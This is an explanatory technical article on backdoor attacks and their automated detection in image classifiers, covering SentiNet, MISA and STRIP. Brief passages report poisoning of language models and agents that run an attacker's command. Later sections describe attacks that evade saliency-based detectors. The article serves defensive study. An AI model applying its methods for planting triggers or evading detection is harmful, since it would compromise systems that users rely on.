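# Automated detection and removal of backdoor triggers with saliency maps and generative models

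## Backdoors, triggers and saliency maps

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves when an input contains the trigger, a pattern the attacker chose in advance. In an image classifier, this usually means that the model assigns any picture with the trigger to one fixed class, the target class, whatever the picture shows. Many papers call a backdoor a "Trojan". The first demonstrations on deep neural networks date from 2017. Ordinary testing does not expose a backdoor because testers do not have the trigger.

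Two families of automated defence address this problem. One computes a saliency map, which scores each part of an input by how much it influenced the model's output, and then evaluates the map with a second classifier or a statistical test. The other uses a generative model, which produces images or text, to regenerate the input so that the trigger stops working.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

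The usual method is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds altered examples to the training data. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, did this to a traffic-sign detector trained on a dataset of 8,612 images of US signs. They copied some of the training images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each stop sign, and changed the label on the copies from "stop" to "speed limit". Then they trained the network on the originals and the copies together, without changing its architecture. The network learned to tell signs apart from the originals, and the copies led it to associate a yellow square with a speed limit.

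On clean images, the backdoored detector averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, which might have made a user suspicious if they checked each class. A user who looked only at the average would probably have accepted the model.

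An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor when a company outsources its training, downloads a ready-made model or gathers data from sources it does not control. These routes are still open, and *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and saved models can lead to malicious code running on a user's machine.

A small number of poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of normal text, then a keyword, then gibberish. With 250 of these documents in the training data, models of every size produced gibberish after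 the keyword, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Larger training sets did not dilute the attack, although many people had assumed they would.

In its own account of the study, Anthropic cautions that gibberish is a low-stakes behaviour and that more harmful backdoors may be harder to plant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since planted a harmful backdoor using a larger amount of poisoned text, 0.1% of the training data. Their backdoored agents ran an attacker's command on the user's computer, and later training on clean data did not remove the behaviour.

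### Patch, blended and input-specific triggers

For images, one formula covers most ways of applying a trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, give it in a general form, which in simpler notation is:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · d

Here x is the clean image and x′ is the same image with the trigger. The pattern d is an array of colours the same size as the image. The mask m gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, which sets how much the pattern overwrites the image there. Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 in the clean image and 255 in the pattern. With m = 0 the pixel stays at 100, and with m = 1 it becomes 255. With m = 0.2 it becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131, a change that a viewer could easily miss.

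In a patch trigger, m is 1 inside one small region and 0 everywhere else. The yellow square on the stop sign is an example.

A blended trigger uses a low value of m, often across the whole image. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) blended a Hello Kitty cartoon into photographs of faces. In their tests, 115 poisoned photographs in a training set of around 600,000 could be enough for a success rate above 80%. The attacker can keep the cartoon faint in the training data, where somebody might look, then make it stronger during the attack, because a stronger blend succeeds more often. A person standing in front of a camera can't easily alter every pixel, so Chen and colleagues also tested glasses as a trigger.

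An input-specific trigger differs from one image to the next. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained a small generator network to produce such triggers, and trained the classifier alongside it. About a tenth of the time, a training image was given its own trigger and the target label. About another tenth of the time, it was given a trigger made for a different image and kept its true label. This taught the classifier to output the target label only when the trigger matched the image. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the attack succeeded on 99.32% of images with their own trigger. When Nguyen and Tran swapped the triggers between images, the classifier still labelled 88.16% correctly. This is a problem for any defence that recovers a suspected trigger from one image and tests it on others.

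*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) gets the same effect by using an encoder network to hide a short message in each picture. Researchers still test defences against all three types of trigger. For example, *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) includes one attack of each type.

### What a saliency map is

A saliency map, or attribution map, shows which parts of an input led the model towards a particular output. The most direct way to make one for an image is to cover one part, run the model again and record how far the class score drops, then repeat for every other part. This works, but it takes many model runs per image.

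Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, needs one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. It relies on the way a convolutional network processes an image. The late layers hold a stack of small grids, or feature maps, and each grid records where in the image a certain feature appears. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its importance for the class in question, and adds the grids up:

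αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ)

In the first line, y is the model's score for the class, Aₖ is the k-th feature map, and Z is the number of cells in the map. The gradient ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) measures how much the score would change if the value in row i and column j rose slightly. Averaging it over all the cells gives the weight αₖ. The second line adds up the weighted maps and applies ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included this step to keep only the features that raise the score, and without it their maps sometimes highlighted more than the target class.

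In an example small enough to work by hand, a stop sign has a sticker in its bottom right quarter, and the network's last convolutional layer has only two feature maps, each 2 × 2. Map A₁ responds to the shape and colour of a stop sign, and map A₂ responds to the sticker. The network classifies the image as "speed limit", so y is the score for that class.

Let the four gradients for A₁ be −0.1, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.2. Their average is α₁ = −0.2, so strengthening the stop-sign feature tends to lower the "speed limit" score. Let the gradients for A₂ be 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, which gives α₂ = 0.5.

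| Quarter of the image | A₁ | A₂ | −0.2 · A₁ + 0.5 · A₂ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Top right | 2 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The finished map is blank except over the sticker. If the weights for the class "stop" were 0.6 and −0.5, the four cells of its map would come to 1.8, 1.2, 1.2 and 0, and the map would highlight the sign but not the sticker. Defenders therefore usually compute the map for the class the model predicted.

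Real feature maps are only slightly larger than this. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional layer gives a 14 × 14 grid, so each cell corresponds to a square of 16 × 16 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide. A small sticker will show up as a blob in roughly the right place, without a clear outline.

### Why the trigger should stand out, and why a person cannot check

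A useful trigger has to work on any image the attacker adds it to, so it has to outweigh everything else in the image that raises the scores of other classes. Wang and colleagues describe this as a shortcut, an extra dimension in the model's representation of its inputs. An image with the trigger has a high value along that dimension, and the model assigns it to the target class regardless of its other features.

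In one of their traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present. Grad-CAM normally uses this layer to compute its map, so the map for the target class should be bright over the trigger and dim elsewhere. The attacker also has a reason not to make the trigger too small. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) compared attacks across several networks and datasets and found that the size of the trigger affected an attack's success more than the share of poisoned images did.

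The argument is strongest for patch triggers. If the trigger is a faint pattern spread over the whole image, the saliency map has no single region to highlight. Some attackers also design their triggers to leave no visible mark on the map.

A person who looked at one map of the doctored stop sign would probably notice the bright spot at the bottom. However, a car camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 images an hour, and the car has to act on each one before anybody could look at its map. A bright corner is also suspicious without proving that there is a backdoor, because models without one sometimes rely on odd parts of a picture, such as a background that happened to go with a certain class in the training data. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find biases of this kind. An automated test can compare each map with many maps from clean images and apply the same threshold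 every time, and its designers can measure how often it is wrong.

### Generative models as a repair tool

When an input is flagged as suspicious, rejecting it may not be an option, since the car still has to identify the sign. Purification alters the input so that the trigger no longer works but the true class stays recognisable, and generative models suit this task. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and training the two against each other makes the output more realistic. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and can turn pure noise into an image by removing a little at each step. Both can do inpainting, filling a removed part of an image with plausible content. A model trained on clean pictures will tend to fill the lower part of a stop sign with more stop sign, because yellow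 squares are rare there. However, it may also replace genuine detail that the classifier needed.

### How researchers measure a defence

Four measures recur in this field:

- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's chosen result. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, leave out images that belong to the target class anyway, since these would count as successes without any attack.
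- Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model classifies correctly. For a model with a defence, the figure should come from a test with the defence running.
- True positive rate is the share of triggered inputs that a detector flags.
- False positive rate is the share of clean inputs that a detector flags by mistake.

None of these metrics is sufficient alone. A defence that blurred every image beyond recognition would lower the ASR but make the classifier useless. When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false positive rate can raise mostly false alarms. If 100 inputs in 100,000 carry a trigger, a detector with a true positive rate of 97% and a false positive rate of 5% catches 97 attacks and raises 4,995 false alarms, so about one alarm in fifty is real.

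### What the defender has to work with

Published results are comparable only between defences that assume similar access. A white-box defender can see inside the model, including its weights, feature maps and gradients, and Grad-CAM requires this access. A black-box defender can only submit inputs and read the outputs, as is normal for customers who use a model over the internet. They can still cover or repaint parts of an image and check whether the output changes, but this takes many more queries.

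A defender may also have clean images. Wang and colleagues assume that the defender has the model and a set of correctly labelled samples. In Guo and colleagues' setting, the user of an outsourced model may also have some clean data, but receives the model too late to inspect its training. A defender can use clean images to learn what normal saliency maps look like, set a threshold for alarms or train a generative model.

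Examples of the trigger are much harder to get, because the attacker has good reason to keep it secret. This rules out training a detector on both clean and triggered inputs. Some defenders instead use a one-class classifier, which is trained only on clean examples and flags inputs that do not resemble them.

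## SentiNet: testing the salient region on other images

SentiNet detects patch triggers by combining a saliency map with a one-class classifier. It finds the part of an image that most influenced the model, pastes that part onto other images, and checks whether the model's output on them changes. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino presented the method at a security workshop in *SentiNet* (2020). Their longer preprint, also titled *SentiNet* (2018), contains the backdoor results, which the workshop paper omits.

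The method depends on triggers changing the model's output across images more reliably than parts of ordinary objects do. A dog's ears may be the most influential part of its photograph, but pasting them onto a photograph of a bus will rarely make the model output "dog". A patch trigger pasted onto the bus will usually produce the target class, because the attacker needs it to work on any image.

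Chou and colleagues also wanted to detect adversarial patches, which are stickers that an attacker designs to fool a model nobody has tampered with. One well-known patch makes image classifiers output "toaster". Like a patch trigger, an adversarial patch sits in one small region and works on many images. SentiNet looks only for these two properties, so the defender does not need an example of either attack.

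### Finding the suspect region

SentiNet first records the model's prediction for the whole image, which is "speed limit" for the stop sign with a yellow sticker. It then looks for other classes that the image might contain by using selective search, an algorithm that follows edges and patterns to propose regions that could be separate objects. SentiNet runs the model on each region and keeps the k classes with the highest confidence, excluding the class predicted for the whole image.

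This step is meant to recover the true class. A patch trigger covers only a small area, so some proposed regions will not contain it, and the model should classify those correctly. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Chou and colleagues set k to 2 because each picture contains about 1.5 classes on average.

Next, SentiNet computes a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and turns it into a mask of every cell above 15% of the map's maximum. In the worked example of Grad-CAM above, the maximum is 1.8, so the mask would include every cell above 0.27. This low threshold makes the mask likely to cover the whole trigger, but the mask can also include parts of the real object.

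To trim the mask, SentiNet makes a mask for each proposed class and subtracts it from the original. Suppose the "speed limit" mask covers the sticker and the lower edge of the sign, while the "stop" mask covers the sign except for the sticker. Subtracting the "stop" mask leaves only the sticker. SentiNet also keeps the untrimmed mask, so with two proposed classes (k = 2) it has three candidate regions to test.

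### Pasting the region onto clean images

The defender needs a set of clean test images, which often come with a model. SentiNet cuts the suspect region out of the input, lays it over each test image and runs the model on the resulting images. A test image counts as "fooled" if the model gives it the same class as the suspect input.

A region can produce a high count without containing a trigger. A large region may hide the main object in the test image, and the model will then probably misclassify the image whatever the region shows. The salient region from a photograph in which a stop sign fills the frame could do this without any backdoor.

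SentiNet controls for this by repeating the test with an inert pattern, such as random noise, in place of the region's contents. This pattern covers the same pixels but should not push the model towards any class. If the model remains confident on the images with the inert pattern, the region was not hiding much, and its contents must have caused the errors. If confidence drops, covering those pixels may be enough to explain the errors.

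The two tests produce two numbers:

Fooled = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ with the region) = y]

AvgConf = (1/N) · Σᵢ conf(xᵢ with noise)

Here N is the number of clean test images, xᵢ is one of them, f gives the model's prediction, and y is the class the model predicted for the suspect input. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The second line averages the model's confidence in whatever class it outputs for each image with noise on it, whether or not that class is correct.

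### The second classifier

The classifier that makes the final decision uses only these two numbers. Before using SentiNet, the defender runs a set of clean images through the procedure and plots each one, with average confidence on the x-axis and the share of fooled images on the y-axis. Clean images with a small salient region should appear at the bottom right, since the region fools few images and the noise barely lowers confidence. Those with a large region will be further up and to the left. A patch trigger should appear at the top right, because it fools most images despite covering very little of them.

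Chou and colleagues built a one-class classifier by fitting a curve to the clean points, and SentiNet flags any input that falls beyond the curve. They had considered a separate threshold for each number, but it was hard to know where to set the thresholds or which number mattered more.

The following example uses invented numbers to show the calculation for one triggered and one clean input. It assumes 100 clean test images and a fitted curve that is a straight line, Fooled = 1.2 − AvgConf.

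| | Stop sign with a sticker | Clean stop sign, close up |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | Speed limit | Stop |
| Suspect region | Small, over the sticker | Large, over most of the sign |
| Test images fooled | 94 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Average confidence with noise | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Limit on the share fooled | 1.2 − 0.88 = 0.32 | 1.2 − 0.45 = 0.75 |
| Result | 0.94 is above 0.32, so SentiNet flags it | 0.62 is below 0.75, so SentiNet accepts it |

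A simpler detector that raised an alarm whenever a region fooled the model on more than half the test images would have flagged both. The noise test prevents a false alarm on the clean stop sign by showing that a blank shape of the same size would also have disrupted the model.

### Results on faces and road signs

In the preprint, Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on two backdoored models. On the face-recognition model, SentiNet flagged 365 of the 368 images on which the trigger had worked, or 99.2%. Guo and colleagues list a true negative rate of 99% for the same test, so SentiNet wrongly flagged about one clean face in a hundred.

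The road-sign results were weaker. SentiNet flagged 114 of 134 triggered images (85.1%) and also 19 of 145 clean ones, a false positive rate of 13.1% (the preprint's text mislabels this result). At that rate, the car camera in the earlier example would set off about 14,000 false alarms an hour. The samples are also small, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 90%.

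Chou and colleagues attribute the difference to coarse heatmaps. If the sign is small in the picture, one cell of the Grad-CAM map may cover much of it. For example, if a sticker of 12 × 12 pixels lies across the corner where four cells meet, and each cell is 16 pixels wide, a mask made of those cells measures 32 × 32 pixels, about seven times the area of the sticker.

An oversized mask affects both numbers. The pasted region includes pieces of the original sign and hides more of the test image, and the noise lowers the classifier's confidence more because it fills the same larger area. A triggered input therefore moves left on the plot, towards the clean images with large salient regions. Clean inputs have oversized masks too, so their points are more scattered and the curve separates the two groups less well.

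The preprint also covers adversarial patches. For a test with two patches, the results table lists a detection rate of 99.2%, but the text gives 368 out of 369, which would be 99.7%. Chou and colleagues also printed a patch and filmed it, and they report that SentiNet detected it with high reliability. Their main average true positive rate, 96.22%, excludes this video. The average true negative rate was 95.36%, so SentiNet wrongly flagged about one clean input in twenty.

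### What later tests found

Other researchers have since run SentiNet on their own backdoors. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang et al., 2019) and *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma et al., 2022) both used CIFAR-10 and a set of German road signs in 43 classes. Each tested an ordinary trigger and one that breaks an assumption SentiNet relies on.

Tang and colleagues built a backdoor that works only on images from one class. They added the trigger to some images from that source class and gave them the target label, as in ordinary data poisoning. They also added the trigger to images from a few other classes but kept the correct labels. The network learned to misclassify an image as the target class only when it contained both the trigger and an object from the source class. In one version of the attack, 2% of the training images had false labels and 1% were correctly labelled images with the trigger.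 The backdoor then worked on 98.0% of triggered images from the source class, and the network misclassified only 4.7% of those from other classes.

SentiNet pastes the suspect region onto images from a mixture of classes, so this trigger will fail on most of them. In the invented example above, 100 test images spread evenly over 43 classes would include two or three from the source class. The sticker would fool those and about 5 of the others, for a total of about 7 instead of 94. That is below the limit of 32, so SentiNet would accept the image.

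The experiment confirmed this even though Tang and colleagues made the task easier by giving SentiNet the trigger's exact location instead of a Grad-CAM mask. The triggered images ended up in the bottom right of the plot, among the clean ones. To catch 95% of them, SentiNet would also have to flag 82.6% of clean road signs.

Ma and colleagues rebuilt SentiNet from the description in its paper and tested it on Nguyen and Tran's input-specific triggers. It did not detect any of them. These triggers defeat the paste test because they do not work on other images. Each trigger is also spread over several separate parts of the image, so there is no single region to cut out.

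| Test | Trigger | German road signs: true / false positive rate | CIFAR-10: true / false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Works on every class | 95% / 0.08% | 95% / 0% |
| Tang and colleagues | Works on one class only | 95% / 82.6% | 95% / 85.9% |
| Ma and colleagues | Same for every image | 91.5% / 3.6% | 90.3% / 2.9% |
| Ma and colleagues | Different for each image | 0% / not given | 0% / not given |

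Tang and colleagues fixed the true positive rate at 95% and measured how many false alarms that caused. Ma and colleagues reported precision, the share of alarms that are real. The false positive rates in their rows follow from that precision and their test set of 2,000 triggered and 2,000 clean images.

For ordinary triggers, both groups found far fewer false alarms on road signs than Chou and colleagues did, although they used different images and networks. SentiNet can evidently work well on road signs, and the 13.1% in the original test is probably due more to the network tested than to the use of road signs.

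Ma and colleagues also compared SentiNet with STRIP, which blends the whole suspect image with clean ones and checks whether the prediction stays the same. STRIP needs only black-box access and no saliency map. It caught 86.7% of the fixed triggers on road signs and 87.8% on CIFAR-10, a few points below SentiNet. Locating the suspect region therefore improved detection of these triggers modestly, and a defender who cannot see inside the model would detect only slightly fewer of them by using STRIP. STRIP's detection rates also fell sharply on input-specific triggers, to 23.0% and 20.9%.

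### Large and faint triggers

Chou and colleagues found that SentiNet fails on large semi-transparent patches. Much of this failure comes from the paste test. When a patch covers most of an image, the region SentiNet cuts out does too, and the noise in the control test hides nearly everything in the test images. If this lowers the average confidence to 0.15, the limit in the invented example becomes 1.2 − 0.15 = 1.05. No region can fool more than 100% of the images, so SentiNet can never raise an alarm in this case.

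Transparent triggers are also difficult for SentiNet because the cut-out region contains both the original picture and the faint pattern over it. SentiNet cannot separate the two before pasting the region onto other images.

In the workshop paper, Chou and colleagues acknowledge that SentiNet does not handle attacks that alter most of an image's pixels. They also question whether changes that large should count as attacks, since a large enough photograph of a real toaster will also make a classifier output "toaster". This argument is reasonable for adversarial patches but does not apply to blended triggers. A person's face is still easy to recognise under a faint cartoon, so a change in the model's output is plainly an error.

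Recent work treats SentiNet's reliance on a compact bright region in the saliency map as a basic limit. *TCAP* (2026), which proposes a backdoor detector for models that handle both images and text, describes SentiNet as ineffective against blended triggers and triggers in the wording of a text, because neither produces such a region. A survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), still includes SentiNet among the main detectors for patches, but finds that newer defences rely less on a trigger's location and more on other signs, such as unusual frequencies in the image.

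*Jujutsu* (2021), a defence against adversarial patches, reduces the covering problem for smaller patches without a noise test. It places the suspect region on the part of the other image that matters least to the model's prediction, according to that image's saliency map. The main object stays visible, so a benign region should leave the prediction unchanged, while a patch should still override it. Jujutsu also smooths the suspect image's saliency map before looking for the brightest point. An adversarial patch tends to produce a dense cluster of high values that stays bright after smoothing, while the scattered high values on a real object fade.

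### Attempts to get past SentiNet

An attacker who knows about SentiNet could try to keep the trigger out of the mask. Chou and colleagues tested this with adversarial patches on VGG-16, a standard image classifier with no backdoor, and assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the model and of SentiNet.

Grad-CAM is easy to manipulate for an attacker who can change every pixel. By adding noise across the whole image, Chou and colleagues could make the heatmap match a chosen target almost exactly. An attacker with a sticker can change only the area it covers, which gives much less control over the heatmap. When Chou and colleagues put the noise in the top left corner and tried to make the heatmap light up at the bottom right, the bright area stayed near the noise.

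They then tried to make the patch itself disappear from the heatmap. This worked, but the patch fooled the classifier less often as it became less visible in the heatmap. They next optimised patches for both goals together, varying the weight on each. For every weighting, they made 40 patches and put each on 100 images, giving 4,000 test images. They counted a patch as hidden if the Grad-CAM region covered less than half of it. At the best weighting, about 10% of the images both fooled the classifier and hid the patch.

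These tests are good evidence about stickers that an attacker designs for a model they have not tampered with. They do not cover the case where a backdoor attacker also trained the model and could have shaped its saliency maps during training.

Chou and colleagues argued that some other attacks were unlikely to succeed, but did not test them. In one, part of the patch might look like a second class, so that SentiNet would subtract that part from its mask. They thought such a patch would be very hard to make, since it would have to stop working when that part was missing, and they left the question to other researchers. They also considered an attacker who trains the model to respond to the noise pattern, which would invalidate the control test. The defender can prevent this by choosing the pattern after receiving the model, and random noise is hard for the attacker to predict.

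Attackers can also weaken a trigger on purpose. *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023) studies backdoors in a learned pattern that is added to input images to adapt a fixed model to a new task. SentiNet already missed 35.2% of triggered inputs when the fixed model was CLIP, which learns from paired images and text. In a further test, limiting the strength of the attack reduced its success rate to 61.56%, and SentiNet missed 37.1% of triggered inputs. An attacker who needs to succeed only some of the time might well accept the lower success rate, particularly if failed attempts have no consequences.

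### Delay

With 100 clean images and three candidate regions, SentiNet must run the model 300 times with the regions and another 300 times with noise, in addition to the runs for the regions from selective search. These runs can be batched, but they still take time.

Chou and colleagues estimate the delay at about 2.5 seconds per image. They assumed that a pass through the model takes 0.1 seconds, but the pass they measured took about 2.5 seconds by itself, so the delay on their own equipment was probably longer. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 35 metres in 2.5 seconds, which is too far to travel while waiting for a decision about a stop sign.

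The check runs faster on newer hardware. Ma and colleagues measured 0.11 seconds per image on a single graphics card released in 2020, using road-sign images only 32 pixels wide. A camera recording 30 frames a second captures about three frames in that time, so a car with one such card could not check every frame. It could check some of the frames, or only those the model classifies as showing a sign that would change how the car drives.

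## MISA: a one-class classifier trained on attribution maps

*MISA* (Kiourti, Li and colleagues, 2021) trains a one-class classifier on the saliency maps themselves, whereas SentiNet uses its map only to choose which region to cut out. MISA also computes maps for the network's inner layers to find triggers that leave no bright spot on the image, such as photo filters and faint patterns.

MISA checks each image as it arrives. The defender needs white-box access to the model and a set of clean images, but no examples of the trigger. Kiourti and colleagues assume that the attacker poisoned a small part of the training data and chose a trigger that makes the model assign any image to one target class.

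### Misattributions

The name MISA comes from "misattribution", an attribution map that falls outside the distribution of maps from clean images, such as one whose highest values are on a sticker.

An odd photograph can also produce an odd map, so the definition adds that the map of a triggered image should be "persistently out of distribution". This means that if the defender keeps the features with high attribution and replaces all the others with values from clean images, the network should still output the same class with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is small. SentiNet's paste test relies on the same property, but in MISA a "feature" can be either a pixel or a value inside the network.

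### Integrated Gradients

Kiourti and colleagues define their maps with Integrated Gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It compares the input with a neutral baseline, usually a black image, and divides the difference in the model's score among the pixels:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here xᵢ is pixel i of the input, bᵢ is the same pixel in the baseline, and F is the model's score for the predicted class. As α goes from 0 to 1, the image changes from the baseline to the input. The formula averages the gradient of F with respect to pixel i along this path, then multiplies it by the pixel's total change in value, xᵢ − bᵢ. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral.

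The averaging corrects a fault in plain gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate with the one-input model F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its score rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a plain gradient attributes none of the score to the input. On the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average slope, 0.5, by the distance, 2, to get an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the score. Plain gradients could miss a strong trigger for the same reason, because once the trigger has pushed the score close to its maximum, small changes to the trigger barely affect the score.

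In general, the attributions add up to the input's score minus the baseline's score. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that others have since found counterexamples to this claim, and they prove that the method is unique under four different sets of conditions.

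The choice of baseline matters more for finding triggers. A pixel with the same value in the input and the baseline gets zero attribution, whatever its effect on the output. A black sticker would therefore disappear from a map made with a black baseline. Kiourti and colleagues found a milder form of this problem with grey triggers, which they recovered less well in some positions.

The MISA experiments used a faster method, DeepSHAP, which passes differences from the baseline back through the network. The baseline was a black image for three datasets and a set of clean images for the fourth. DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, which Sundararajan and colleagues criticise because it can give different maps for two networks with identical outputs. This probably matters little for MISA, which only compares maps from the same network.

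Attribution also works for an inner layer. As the image moves from the baseline to the input, the values in that layer change too, and *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) gives a version of Integrated Gradients that integrates along the path they take.

### The one-class support vector machine

The classifier in MISA is a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around clean examples and treats anything outside it as an anomaly. It measures the similarity of two maps, a and c, with a Gaussian kernel:

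k(a, c) = exp(−γ · ‖a − c‖²)

Identical maps have a similarity of 1, and similarity falls towards 0 as the distance between maps increases. A larger γ makes it fall faster. To classify a new map, the SVM computes a weighted sum of its similarities to the training maps and subtracts a threshold. It accepts the map if the result is positive and flags it as an anomaly if the result is negative. Training sets the weights and the threshold. The training maps with non-zero weights are called "support vectors".

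A setting called ν limits the fraction of training maps that may fall outside the boundary. Kiourti and colleagues set it to 0.7, so as many as 5,600 of 8,000 training maps could lie outside, even though all of them come from clean images. They wanted a tight boundary because clean images often have high attribution values in the same places as a trigger, and a looser boundary would let triggered images in. In their tests, raising ν above 0.7 improved detection only a little more. A defender would not have the triggered images needed to tune ν this way, but could reuse the same value.

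They trained a separate SVM for each model on 8,000 to about 10,100 clean maps. That is a lot of data for a defender who is assumed to have only a small validation set.

### Cutting out the suspect features

If the SVM detects an anomaly, MISA runs a paste test. It keeps every feature whose attribution is more than two standard deviations above the map's mean and sets the others to zero. It then adds the remaining features to 100 clean images from other classes. If the predictions for at least 50 of these images change to the class predicted for the suspect image, MISA flags the suspect image.

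The cut-off suits small triggers. Suppose a map has 100 pixels, and the four under a sticker each have an attribution of 0.1 while the rest have 0. The mean is 0.004 and the standard deviation is about 0.0196, so the cut-off is about 0.043 and all four pixels exceed it. If the trigger covers 30 pixels with the same attribution, the mean is 0.03 and the standard deviation is about 0.046, so the cut-off rises to about 0.122 and none of the pixels exceed it. In any map, at most a fifth of the values can be two standard deviations above the mean, so MISA can never remove all of a filter that covers the whole image.

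MISA has no equivalent of SentiNet's random-noise test, and its 50% threshold is the same simple rule that would have flagged the clean close-up of a stop sign in the SentiNet example. On the image itself, the limit of a fifth of the pixels gives some protection against covering up the test images.

MISA first checks the image at the pixel level. If it does not flag the image, it repeats the procedure at the network's inner layers, one after another, and accepts the image only if no check flags it. Checking more layers can catch triggers that earlier checks missed, but it can also flag more clean images by mistake.

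### Tests on 409 backdoored models

Kiourti and colleagues trained 409 backdoored models and four clean ones on four sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), CIFAR-10 and German road signs. They kept only models with an attack success rate of around 90% or more.

In 376 of the models, the trigger was fixed. These triggers included patches 3, 5 or 8 pixels wide, scattered single pixels, random noise, three Instagram filters and "smooth" patterns, whose brightness changes gradually across the image. The other 33 models responded to "dynamic" triggers, which the attacker draws from a set of patches and a set of positions. Dynamic triggers still work on every image, unlike Nguyen and Tran's input-specific triggers. Kiourti and colleagues did not test input-specific triggers or triggers that work on only one source class. Both should be difficult for MISA because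 its paste test, like SentiNet's, needs a trigger that works on other images.

The networks were small, and those for CIFAR-10 classified only about 80% of clean images correctly, so the results may not hold for larger models and photographs.

### Comparison with STRIP

The main comparison is with STRIP, the black-box detector that came a few points behind SentiNet in Ma and colleagues' tests. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blend the suspect image with N clean images, one at a time, and run the model on each blend. A clean image should lose its influence when another picture covers it, which leaves the model unsure. A trigger should survive the blending and keep the model confident in the target class. STRIP measures this with entropy:

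H = −(1/N) · Σₙ Σᵢ pₙᵢ · log₂ pₙᵢ

Here pₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i for blend n. If the model splits its probability equally between two classes, that blend has an entropy of 1. If it gives 99% to one class and 1% to another, the entropy is about 0.08. STRIP flags an image when the average entropy is low. This average measures how unsure the model is about each blend, although Gao and colleagues describe it as a measure of how much the predicted class varies. A model that confidently predicted a different class for every blend would also have a low average entropy.

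To set the threshold, the defender measures the entropy of clean images and fits a normal distribution to the values. For one CIFAR-10 model, the mean was 0.97 and the standard deviation 0.30, so a threshold of about 0.28 should flag 1% of clean images.

In their own tests, Gao and colleagues caught every triggered image on CIFAR-10 and road signs at this setting, and missed 1.85% of the handwritten digits that had a small square as the trigger. STRIP also perfectly separated clean images from those with a faint Hello Kitty across the whole picture, a type of trigger that SentiNet handles badly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP does not work for triggers that only affect images from certain source classes.

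Gao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that added randomly labeled blends of triggered and clean images to the training data, so that blending would make the model unsure even when a trigger was present. The ASR was still 99.95%, and triggered and clean images had similar entropies. However, the entropy of clean images rose above 3, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, and a defender would probably notice this when setting the threshold.

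Kiourti and colleagues got much worse results from STRIP than its inventors had. The table gives average true and false positive rates for fixed triggers.

| Dataset | STRIP: true / false positive rate | MISA: true / false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 49.8% / 1.8% | 90.8% / 0.5% |
| Clothing | 71.9% / 0.6% | 97.6% / 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.8% / 3.0% | 98.6% / 15.0% |
| German road signs | 26.2% / 0.0% | 99.3% / 18.7% |

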